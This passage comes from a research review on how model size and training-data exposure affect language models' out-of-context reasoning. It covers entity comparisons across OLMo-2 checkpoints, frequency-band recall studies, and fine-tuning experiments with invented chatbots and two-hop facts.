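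A model that links documents by theme could use a fact worded very differently from the question, so greater size might partly make up for having few paraphrases of the fact in the training data. The evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic has not released these models or their pretraining text, so outsiders can't check that every size processed the same amount of text, as they can with OLMo-2. The method also estimates the effect of small changes to a finished model. Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger reorganisations during training, which may be how a model learns to combine facts.

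### Comparing two countries from memory

The most detailed evidence from a matched family comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model can say which of two countries is larger when the prompt gives neither area. This is out-of-context reasoning because the model has to recall both areas and compare them without writing anything down. It is not a two-hop question, though, because neither look-up needs the other's result, and a model could do both at the same time.

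A model could answer which of two countries is larger without comparing their areas. France covers 0.55 million square kilometres and Brazil 8.51 million, but the training text mentions France 211 million times and Brazil 67 million times. A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country would choose France, as would a model that always picks the first country named, if the question names France first. Only a model that uses the areas would reliably choose Brazil.

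To find out which method a model was using, Chan and colleagues predicted its choices with a logistic regression on three inputs:

P(model picks the first country) = σ(w₀ + w₁ log(mentions₁/mentions₂) + w₂ log(area₁/area₂))

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and the constant w₀ captures a preference for one position in the question. When the question names France first, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of mentions is about 0.5 and that of the areas is about −1.2, so the two push the prediction in opposite directions. The researchers then removed one input at a time. If the regression predicts 90% of a model's choices with all three inputs and 72% without the areas, the areas have a "drop-one accuracy" of 18 percentage points, and the model's choices depend heavily on them.

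They applied this to 26 first-stage checkpoints of each OLMo-2 model. All four models first favoured the country with more mentions, and then favoured one position in the question. The 1B and 7B models kept doing so through the last checkpoint. The 13B model began to use the countries' areas at about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32B model at about 400 billion.

| Tokens processed | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
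|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 62.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 56.4% |
| 400 billion | 50.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| 3.5 trillion | 55.5% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| End of first stage (3.9 to 5 trillion) | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

These are the models' accuracies, and random guessing would give 50%. The 13B model was mostly guessing by frequency after 9 billion tokens and had started to use the areas by 1 trillion. Its accuracy only rose from about 67% to about 68%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the change of method. Frequency is a good shortcut here because writers tend to mention large countries more often.

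By the end of the first stage, the 1B and 7B models still did not use the areas, although they had processed about ten times as much text as the 32B model had when it began to use them. This is strong evidence that size matters for this task.

We can also use the thresholds to check whether extra text can replace parameters. The 13B model is about 2.5 times smaller than the 32B model and needed 2.5 times as many tokens. If that proportion held at smaller sizes, the 7B model should have started using the areas at about 1.9 trillion tokens. It processed twice that many without doing so, so the rule seems to fail somewhere between 7 and 13 billion parameters. However, the rule is based on only two thresholds, and the 1B model is of little use for testing it because it would have needed 13 trillion tokens.

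Chan and colleagues conclude that the smaller models lack the capacity to learn the task. But the study scored only the comparisons, not whether each model could state the areas. A model that remembers most areas badly would fail in the same way as one that remembers them well but can't compare them. The larger models could therefore be doing better because they recall the areas better.

The size at which a model succeeds also depends on the question. The researchers tested the 32B model on nine kinds of comparison, including people's birth years, films' box-office takings and universities' endowments. After 1 trillion tokens of training, it was right on 80% of the country comparisons but did little better than chance on which of two universities was founded more recently. Whichever university came first in the question, it chose correctly for 35% of pairs and wrongly for 30%. For the rest,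 its answer depended on the order.

### How far checkpoints can be trusted

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ability often doesn't grow smoothly with training tokens. Taking a threshold from checkpoints assumes that it grows fairly smoothly. The paper followed two models from the next generation, OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt listed simple additions and subtractions whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a question whose answer broke the pattern. The 32B model did the arithmetic correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout.

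Another of their tests is closer to out-of-context reasoning. The prompt gave 90 ordinary biographical details about Hitler, such as the name of his dog, without naming him, and then asked questions like who his doctor was. The model has to work out who the person is from the prompt and recall the doctor from training. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, the 32B model named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the follow-up questions rose and fell between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

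The same instability affected inductive out-of-context reasoning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned many checkpoints on distances from an unnamed city to known cities, much as Treutlein and colleagues had done with GPT-3.5. Whether the model could then name the city varied from checkpoint to checkpoint.

A single further training update barely changed the models' answers, so noise from individual steps doesn't explain the swings. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues think that general methods and shallow pattern-matching compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent stretch of text can determine which prevails. As evidence, they continued training a 32B checkpoint on text chosen to favour one or the other. Its performance on the arithmetic test settled in the intended direction, but kept swinging when the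 text was chosen at random.

Two checkpoints therefore differ in which text the model processed most recently as well as in how much it had processed in total. Larger models used the general method more often, but they still had swings. The OLMo-2 accuracies also fluctuate, with the 32B model at 87% after 3 trillion tokens and 79% after 4 trillion. The two thresholds of 400 billion and 1 trillion tokens could easily be off by a few hundred billion. It is harder to blame an unlucky checkpoint for the failure of the 1B and 7B models, since neither used the areas at any point in the run.

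### The same task with controlled text

To test the effect of the text directly, Chan and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each with 163 million parameters. Each model went twice through a training set of about a billion tokens, taken mostly from OLMo-2's natural text. The rest consisted of task sentences, each stating which of two countries had the larger total area. Because each task sentence combines facts about two countries, changing the number of these sentences changes combination exposure while model size stays fixed.

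When task sentences made up none or only 0.01% of the training tokens, the models never used the areas and ended up favouring one position in the question. At 0.1%, they began to use the areas after about 2,500 of roughly 7,500 training steps. At 1%, they did so within the first 1,000 steps, without first favouring one position.

At 0.1%, the models could have memorised many of the answers. If a task sentence takes about 18 tokens, 0.1% of the set is about 55,000 sentences, or an average of two or three for each of the 23,220 pairs of countries. At 0.01%, there would be only about one sentence for every four pairs. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another model with 1% task sentences and left out all sentences about 4,644 of the pairs. Late in training, the model used the countries' areas about as much on these pairs as on the others.

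This rules out simple memorisation of pairs, at least at 1%. But every country in the unseen pairs also appeared in other comparisons. A model could learn from those that Brazil is usually the larger country and Luxembourg the smaller, and rank any two countries without using an area stated in the natural text. It would still be drawing a conclusion from training data, but not by comparing two recalled facts. The task sentences also match the wording of the test exactly, so we don't know whether the models could answer a differently worded question.

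In a second set of runs, at 0.1% task sentences, the researchers changed how evenly the text mentions countries. Originally, the most mentioned country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the least mentioned. Evening out both the natural text and the task sentences reduced that ratio to 11. The models then went through a much weaker stage of guessing by frequency and learned to use the areas sooner. The same happened when the task was to compare countries' economic output.

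Evening out the mentions meant choosing different passages, which changed the text's topics. Chan and colleagues give the example of dropping passages on United States politics and adding some on tropical fruit in Madagascar. Some of the faster learning could come from the new mix of topics.

The experiments on small models show that combination exposure can determine whether a model of fixed size learns the task, and the OLMo-2 checkpoints show that model size can also determine this when the training text is nearly the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that both results reflect one threshold, which depends on how much relevant text a model sees relative to its capacity. Testing this idea would require varying size and text in the same experiment, which they did not do.

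### Two-hop questions with the facts in the prompt

A model that answers a two-hop question wrongly may have failed to recall the facts or failed to combine them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested only the combining step by putting the facts in the prompt. The prompt gives three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. The names are random, so facts memorized in pretraining don't help, and a model that guesses among the three years is right a third of the time.

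Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 trillion tokens of the same filtered and partly rewritten web text. The comparison between sizes is also imperfect here, because the 8B models split text into tokens differently from the smaller ones. At each size, two models were Transformers, the standard design, and six were "linear" models, which replace the Transformer's attention with a running memory of fixed size.

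Only the 8B Transformers did better than guessing, with about 50% accuracy. Every other model stayed within 5 points of the one-third expected from guessing, and putting 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements removed most of the 8B Transformers' advantage. Without unrelated text, all the models were at least 99% accurate at retrieving a birth year that the prompt stated directly, so their difficulty was in following the link from one person to another.

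The 3B and 8B Transformers were trained on the same text, and only the 8B showed any ability, so size helped here. But parameter count alone was not enough, because the 8B linear models did no better than guessing.

This result appears to conflict with that of Khandelwal and Pavlick, whose 1B OLMo-2 model combined facts from memory 26% of the time on tasks where a blind guess is almost never right. One reason may be that their questions involve real books and parks, so the training text could contain the combined fact or a strong association between the two things it connects. Their prompts also included ten worked examples, while Allen-Zhu's had none. If the training text does help models answer natural questions in this way, a model family's composition rate will partly reflect exposure to combined facts, even though models of every size trained on the same text.

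Much smaller Transformers can learn to follow such links if their training text contains enough examples. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments with artificial data, the training text included examples of a multi-hop retrieval task from the start, and a Transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters and extra connections between neighbouring tokens quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the task. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples to pretraining text well before training reaches a trillion tokens, though none of the large runs tested this.

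## Common and rare entities inside one model

A model family holds the training text fixed and varies the model. Researchers can also hold the model fixed and vary the facts. They choose a model with public training text, count how often the text mentions each person, place or thing, group questions into bands by that count, and compare the model's accuracy across bands. Neither size nor total tokens can explain a difference between bands, as in the comparison of Napoleon with the village mayor. If accuracy rises steadily from the rarest band to the most common, exposure probably matters at a fixed size. Greenblatt's subset of better-known facts was a rough version of this design, based on judgement instead of counts.

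### Counting mentions

The simplest way to count how often an entity appears in training data is to search the text for its names. For their country comparisons, Chan and colleagues counted "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." as one country, and included only the text each checkpoint had been trained on. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, searched Dolma, an 11-terabyte open corpus, for every known name of each entity in a large extract from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. About two-thirds of the entities with English names appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times.

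Name searches go wrong when names are ambiguous, because "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or a football team. To avoid this, *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled the entities mentioned in all of English Wikipedia. It combined editors' hyperlinks with the output of two programs. An entity linker used context to decide which entity a name refers to, and the other program connected phrases such as "the team" or "his" to a name elsewhere in the document. This gave about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities.

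They then compared their labels with plain searches, using a language model to judge whether each retrieved passage was about the entity. The labels stayed above 97% precision however many passages they retrieved. Precision fell to 84% for a search on the standard name, and to 27% for one that ignored capital letters and included every alias. Adding name variants catches mentions that a simple search would miss, but it can also add many mentions of something else. He and colleagues add up the counts for all aliases, so their totals may be inflated in this way.

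Whether a model answers correctly also depends on which name the question uses. Pythia's 12B model correctly answers that David Guetta is a DJ, but when the question uses his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answers "actor". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such pairs of names. Changing the spelling rarely affected whether an answer was right, but using an alias or abbreviation affected it much more often.

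Nishida and colleagues then asked whether accuracy depends more on how often the text mentions a person in total or under the particular name in the question. The two counts rise together, so they used partial correlations, which measure how well one count predicts accuracy after accounting for the other. For the 12B Pythia model, the partial correlation with accuracy was 0.14 for the total count and 0.07 for the count of the particular name. When the question used the standard name, the correlations were 0.15 and about zero. Mentions under one name therefore seem to help a model answer questions that use another, which is a good reason to sum over names. The correlations are small, so other factors mostly determine whether any single answer is correct.

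A joint mention is a document or passage that names both entities in a fact, such as Dante and Florence for Dante's birthplace. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text to count such documents. They read a sample of 300 of them and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count is therefore only a rough measure of how often the text states a fact.

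The number of documents that mention both the question entity and the answer is a rough measure, but it predicts accuracy better than counting either entity alone. Among questions with fewer than five of these joint documents, neither the question entity's count nor the answer's count correlated with accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues also found that joint mentions tracked accuracy more closely than the separate counts or Wikipedia page views.

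### Recall of single facts

The early work on frequency tested recall. Kandpal and colleagues gave trivia questions to the BLOOM models and counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. The largest model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On another set of questions, people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate when there were few such documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

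In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for entity frequency. On their 14,000 questions, accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question, and more strongly in larger models. The exceptions were mostly types that a model can guess, such as questions about an object's colour, which models often answered with "red".

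The two studies appear to disagree about whether size helps with rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions, Mallen and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters was 15% accurate, one with 20 billion was 16% accurate and a GPT-3 model was 19% accurate. They concluded that size mainly improves recall of popular facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 joint documents rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people.

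Both results are compatible with a small gain for each tenfold increase in size, and the steady rise with size in Li's more recent probe is too. It therefore seems wrong to say that size does nothing for rare facts.

Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the labelled Wikipedia text. The larger models did better on facts with at least 100 joint passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. If this pattern holds at larger scales, the gain from a bigger model depends on the training text, and is larger for facts that the text covers well. But the sizes span only a factor of six, and all three models are far smaller than the ones whose gains we want to explain.

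### The same fact in both directions

Comparisons between bands always involve different facts. He and colleagues avoided this by asking about the same fact in two orders. For example, a 13B OLMo-2 model accepts that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona. The study used four relations that hold in both directions and paired entities with more than 100,000 mentions ("common") with entities with fewer than 1,000 ("rare"). The table gives the share of true facts that the 32B model accepted.

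| Relation | Common entity first | Rare entity first | Both common, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married to | 71% | 45% | 67% |
| Sibling of | 79% | 68% | 78% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| Shares a border with | 15% | 14% | 67–68% |

The order made a large difference for marriages, a smaller one for siblings and twinned towns, and no statistically significant difference for borders. When both entities were common, the order made no significant difference for any relation. He and colleagues suggest that writers usually put the better-known entity first, so the model learns the fact mostly in that order.

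This evidence has two problems. All the facts in the test were true, so a model that says yes more often when a question opens with a famous name would show the same gap. Also, He and colleagues counted mentions in Dolma, but OLMo-2's first stage of pretraining used a different mixture of text. This mismatch is probably minor, because Kandpal and colleagues compared joint-mention counts across five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one large corpus is usually rare in the others.

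If the order effect is real, it should matter for two-hop questions, because the model has to get from the first entity to the bridge entity. Suppose the first entity, Ann, is obscure and the bridge entity, Ben, is famous. The training text probably mentions their friendship mostly in passages about Ben, but the question requires the model to go from Ann to Ben. Ben's high entity frequency would then help less than we might expect.

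### From recall to reasoning

Better recall of common entities raises two-hop scores even if the composition rate stays the same. Testing whether frequency also affects reasoning requires a task in which the model must use the facts it recalls. Chan and colleagues used such a task, comparing countries, and frequency interfered with the reasoning. Even late in training, their small models were more accurate when the correct answer was also the country mentioned more often, though evening out the mentions weakened the models' early reliance on frequency.

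The 32B OLMo-2 model showed the same bias early in its training. At the first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the nine comparison tasks. These included eight of the nine versions that ask for the lower value, where the more frequently mentioned entity is usually the wrong answer. The model was therefore choosing the more familiar name rather than using partial knowledge of the values. This bias can make scores rise with frequency without any improvement in reasoning.

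Two-hop questions also allow shortcuts. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model can connect them without using the year. It might also name the United States because that is a common answer to questions about host countries.

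The shortcut-free test by Yang and colleagues, cited earlier for its contrast between countries and years as bridge entities, blocks both routes. The researchers chose pairs of facts that writers rarely combine, then searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and dropped every question whose first and last entities, under any alias, appeared in the same document. The search left 7,232 of about 100,000 questions. They also gave each model versions of the question with the first entity removed, and excluded the question if the model still answered correctly, because its original answer might have been a guess.

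They also built a comparison set with almost the same mixture of question types but without these precautions. Averaged over models, the composition rate on the shortcut-free questions was about a third of the rate on the comparison set. They found a similar weakness in the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used with GPT-3. In 85% of those questions, the first and last entities appeared together somewhere in Dolma. The finding that GPT-3's composition rate did not improve with size is therefore based partly on questions that a model could answer without joining facts.

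Shortcuts may explain only part of the drop. A famous person shares documents with far more people and places than an obscure one, so removing questions whose entities are mentioned together probably also removes many questions about famous people. The remaining questions may be harder partly because their entities appear less often in the training data.

GPT-4o's composition rate was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5.7% when it was a year. Its overall rate was 7.6% because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. More than half of the full set asks who won something, such as a Nobel Prize, in the year someone was born. The rate for countries comes from a small sample of 166 questions. Yang and colleagues speculate that models do well on countries because training text often presents facts about a country together or in combination. If so, the cause would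 be exposure to combined facts, which counting mentions of France or Brazil would not measure.

To compare models fairly, Yang and colleagues used only questions for which every model in the comparison knew both single facts. Size still had some effect. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4, and the larger Mistral and Qwen models also beat their smaller relatives. These gains were small compared with the gains from size when the models could write out their steps.

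These models are from 2024. Gemini 3 Pro's much higher score on Greenblatt's test, where most bridges are numbers, suggests that the very low results when the bridge was a year did not reflect a lasting limit. But Greenblatt did not search a corpus for joint mentions, so we can't tell how much of the rise would remain under the stricter filter.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo 7B through its pretraining, where they could check every training sequence. They found 110 two-hop questions for which the model knew both single facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and for 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. The first and last entities had never appeared together in its training text, so a model can sometimes join two facts without having seen them combined.

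This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Karmim and colleagues, whose models failed on people who had never appeared in a joined statement, because the two studies excluded different text. Yang and colleagues excluded text that links a person to one particular answer, but the person could still have appeared in other statements that join two facts, such as one about a war that began in the year of their birth. Karmim and colleagues excluded every joined statement about the person. The OLMo result therefore doesn't show that a model can manage without combination exposure altogether.

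### Why frequency is not a clean cause

Common entities also have more wordings of each fact, more varied contexts and more links to other entities than rare ones, so a rise across bands could come from any of these. A simple model shows the consequence. Suppose that

accuracy = a + b log M + c log P

where M is the number of mentions, P is the paraphrase count, and the logarithms are to base 10. Suppose also that an entity with ten times as many mentions typically has five times as many wordings of each fact. Since log 5 is about 0.7, accuracy rises by b + 0.7c from one tenfold band to the next. If the observed rise is 10 points, then b = 10 and c = 0 would explain it, with mentions doing all the work. So would b = 3 and c = 10, with most of the gain coming from paraphrases.

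The problem is less severe than for models that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Some facts have many mentions but few wordings, such as a line that thousands of websites copy, so a researcher who counted both could estimate b and c separately. Wordings are hard to count, however, because an entity linker finds names rather than statements. Only a third of the joint documents that Kandpal and colleagues checked contained enough information to answer the question.

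Combination exposure is just as easy to miss. In Karmim and colleagues' study, counting biographies would put all the invented people in the same frequency band, but the models could answer two-hop questions only about those who also appeared in joined statements.

Passages that mention both entities in a fact may not be equally useful for learning it. In Gottesman and colleagues' largest model, the facts answered correctly tended to come from text that named both entities outright, while those answered wrongly tended to come from text with more indirect references, such as "he" or "the 47th president". This difference was clearest for facts whose entities appeared together in more than 1,000 passages and absent for those with 10 or fewer. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect references with names and retraining to test whether the wording causes the difference.

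### Estimating the effect of exposure

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate a causal effect without retraining anything. They studied BERT and related models, which fill in a missing word in a sentence. For each subject, they found the object that most often shares a sentence with it, such as Chicago for Barack Obama, and asked how much this raises the chance that the model predicts that object. Their formula is

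P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over all z

Y is the model's prediction of the object, X is whether the object is the one that appears most often with the subject, and do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of observing it. Z is the number of sentences in which the subject and object appear together, sorted into five groups. The method compares the most frequent object with the next most frequent within each group, then averages the results across groups, weighted by group size. Some prompts deliberately expressed a different relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of", to reveal whether a model was relying on how often the words appear together.

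Being the most frequent companion made the prediction 18.5 percentage points more likely in the smaller BERT model and 19.8 points more likely in the larger one. These estimates are valid only if the researchers accounted for everything that affects both companionship and prediction, an assumption they acknowledge they cannot test. Here they adjusted only for the number of shared sentences, so an effect of paraphrase count could be mistaken for an effect of companionship.

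Retraining on altered text gives more convincing evidence. Kandpal and colleagues removed the joint documents for a sample of questions, cutting about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. It did much worse than the original on questions that had many joint documents before the removal.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, changed the training data more precisely. Using early checkpoints of the 1B and 7B OLMo-2 models, they selected facts that each model first answered correctly at a given checkpoint. They then went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the training text between the two, and repeated that part of training with everything else in the same order.

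Replacing the joint documents (those that mentioned both entities), at most 4.7% of the stretch of text, reduced accuracy on the selected facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above what a model would get by always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the learning completely, though this changed between 17% and 44% of the text. Adding joint documents earlier than usual made the models learn the facts sooner. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments.

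Exposure therefore has a causal effect on recall at a fixed model size, but joint mentions explain only part of that recall. The models may have learned the rest from text seen earlier in training, which the researchers left unchanged. Nadkarni and colleagues also mention chains of facts across several documents as a possible source, which would be a form of out-of-context reasoning. The experiments cover a few hundred steps of early training and test only single facts, so they don't show whether more exposure raises the composition rate.

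### From frequency bands to model generations

The slope across bands may not predict how much a new generation of models will gain from more text. For BLOOM's largest model, accuracy rose by at least 30 points between 10 and 10,000 joint documents, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much similar text would move every fact up one band, but accuracy would not necessarily rise by about 10 points.

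The models of Gottesman and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They processed at most 21.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and answered 66% of the questions about well-covered facts. OLMo-2 1B processed about 4 trillion tokens and answered 74%. The BLOOM slope would predict a gain of about 23 points from roughly 185 times as much text, but the gain was only 8. Much of this gap may be due to the kind of text, since a billion tokens of Wikipedia contain far more facts about people and places than a billion tokens of web pages and code. A model of fixed size also has to fit everything else in the larger corpus into the same parameters, and comparing facts within one trained model cannot measure that effect.

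Moving every fact up a band also changes what the bands mean. The slope comes from comparing common facts with rarer ones in the same text, but ten times as much of the same mixture leaves each fact's relative frequency unchanged. For two-hop questions we don't have a slope, because none of these studies reports composition rates by entity frequency.

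## Teaching new facts to models of different sizes by fine-tuning

Researchers can control exposure more tightly by inventing the facts. They write statements about people, companies or chatbots that don't exist, fine-tune models of different sizes on the same documents, and then ask questions whose answers must be inferred from those statements. Every model is trained on the new facts equally often, so if a larger model does better, greater exposure to those facts can't be the reason.

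A researcher can also keep the model fixed and change only the documents, for example by replacing 300 copies of a sentence with 300 different wordings of it. This separates the effect of the number of paraphrases from that of repetition, which is rarely possible with natural text.

### Seven invented chatbots

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues used this design with seven invented chatbots, each with a task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. Quokka answers everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. Of the other three, one answers incorrectly, one picks out a name, and one labels the sentiment of a text.

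The fine-tuning documents describe what these chatbots do but contain no examples of them doing it. The test prompt gives the chatbot's name and a user's question, such as one about the weather. To answer as Pangolin, the model has to reply in German, although the prompt doesn't mention German or the description.

Repeating the same description did not clearly improve accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, for up to five passes through the data. It scored at most 6%, against 2% before fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. When they instead used 300 different wordings of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. They also varied the share of reworded documents while keeping the size of the training set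 fixed. With a share of 10%, the model clearly did better than it had before fine-tuning.

The comparison of model sizes used a slightly easier version of the task. The training data included three more chatbots with 50 worked examples each, so that a model could learn that descriptions predict behaviour. The seven tested chatbots still had no examples. Four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1, an open model family from Meta, were trained this way. The table shows their accuracy, with the average for the four hardest tasks in the last column.

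| Model | All seven tasks | Fixed sentence | Calling code | Opposites | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-3 curie (6.7 billion) | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 8% |
| GPT-3 davinci (175 billion) | 37% | 100% | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 22% | 76% | 0% | 51% | 7% |
| LLaMA-1 13B | 23% | 98% | 0% | 31% | 9% |

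Accuracy rises with model size in GPT-3, but nearly all of the gain comes from three tasks. Calling codes and opposites account for about 19 of the 27 points between ada and davinci, and the fixed-sentence task accounts for about 6. No GPT-3 model answered in German with this prompt. The larger LLaMA model barely beat the smaller one overall and did worse on opposites. Berglund and colleagues found the same upward trend with size using several other prompts and a second set of tasks, so it isn't limited to these seven tasks. But they chose the second set partly because curie could do those tasks when the prompt included the instructions.

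Given enough reworded documents, even the smallest model could recall what each chatbot does when asked in a new prompt, but small models were worse than larger ones at acting on what they recalled. Larger models also needed fewer examples, both to recall a description and to act on it.

A harder version required models to combine facts from two documents. For example, one document stated that a fictitious company, Latent, had released Pangolin, and another stated that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt mentioned only Latent's AI assistant. The best model, LLaMA-1 13B, scored 9%. Scores on most tasks were close to zero, although GPT-3 models answered in German on most inputs when given one particular prompt. These scores are too low and too dependent on the prompt to show much about the effect of model size.

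### How much of the trend is skill at the task

A small model might fail to answer as Aardvark because it doesn't know the calling code for Zimbabwe, even if it can apply the description. To check for this, Berglund and colleagues tested the models without fine-tuning and put the description in the prompt, after some general examples of following instructions. This measures how well each model does the task when it doesn't have to remember what the task is.

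With the description in the prompt, all the models did better than they did from memory, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Between the GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, accuracy rose by more points with the description in the prompt than from memory. Much of the trend in the table could therefore come from larger models being better at opposites and calling codes in general.

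A larger model can score higher from memory without being better at out-of-context reasoning. Suppose a small model scores 40% with the description in the prompt and 20% from memory, and a large one scores 80% and 40%. The large model's accuracy from memory is twice as high, but both models lose half their accuracy when the description moves from the prompt to the training data. The large model is better at the task but no better at using what it learned out of context. In the real data, the ratio between the two scores varied from model to model without a clear trend, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better out-of-context reasoning.

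In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned models on data in which declarative statements conflicted with the statistical pattern of the examples. The statements influenced the models' predictions, somewhat more in larger models. But this influence grew much less with model size than performance on many practical benchmarks does.

### Inferring an unstated pattern

The documents about chatbots state each fact outright, unlike those in the inductive experiments of Treutlein and colleagues. Besides the unnamed cities, their tasks included coins with different biases, unnamed arithmetic functions, and variables whose values the model could infer only from sums. Each training example in the coin task shows only one flip, but telling with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips, so the model has to combine evidence from many examples.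 The probabilities that the models assigned to the two options identified the right coin for 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

The researchers tuned the training settings only on GPT-3.5, so the settings didn't favour GPT-4, which still led on all four shared tasks. On new questions of the kind used in training, GPT-4 predicted distances better, with an average error of about 180 kilometres against 280 for GPT-3.5, but did no better on the other three tasks. Its lead on those three came from using the hidden pattern in new kinds of question, not from learning the training task better.

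This is more informative than a gap in final scores, but it doesn't establish an effect of parameter count, since OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. Treutlein and colleagues also ran one task, the variables with hidden values, on two Llama 3 models whose sizes are public. The model with 8 billion parameters was better at stating a variable's value directly, while the one with 70 billion was better at using the value in other code, so the larger model had no clear advantage.

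### Joining two new facts

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports the most careful attempt to make models join two invented facts. The researchers generated 693 chains of the form "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a made-up city name. Each question-and-answer pair appeared in 30 wordings. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, which asks for the birthplace of the first person's spouse, with and without written steps, so that a model could learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, and the researchers tested models on the two-hop question.

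Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts almost perfectly from this training, and did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four scored at chance. In a further test of the two open models, they gave the right city no more probability than a city taken at random from the other answers, so there was no partial learning either.

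The researchers then tested whether the model fails because it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, and so can't look them up in the right order. They trained Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in layers 0 to 12 and the second in layers 12 to 24, but it still answered at chance. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the chains would be in the right order by luck, so a model limited only by layer order should get about half of the questions right. Extra depth alone would probably not have solved the problem in this setting.

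Two changes to the data did help. When both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions without written steps. Its accuracy fell as more unrelated chains separated the two facts, and reached chance with ten.

The other change was to invent only the first fact of each pair. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on pretraining for the fact that Martin Odersky created Scala. They used 17 such sets of facts and 63 kinds of question. The model answered more than 99% of questions about the new facts, about 65% about the facts from pretraining, and about 20% of the two-hop questions. The composition rate is therefore roughly 0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65), or 31%. This estimate is rough because the averages hide large differences between kinds of question. Even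 so, the model combined a new fact with an old one about a third of the time, although it could not combine two new facts at all.

The wording of the new facts can't explain this difference. The runs with one natural fact used repeated passes through the data without paraphrases, and the researchers found in preliminary tests that paraphrases, learning rate and number of passes did not account for the difference.

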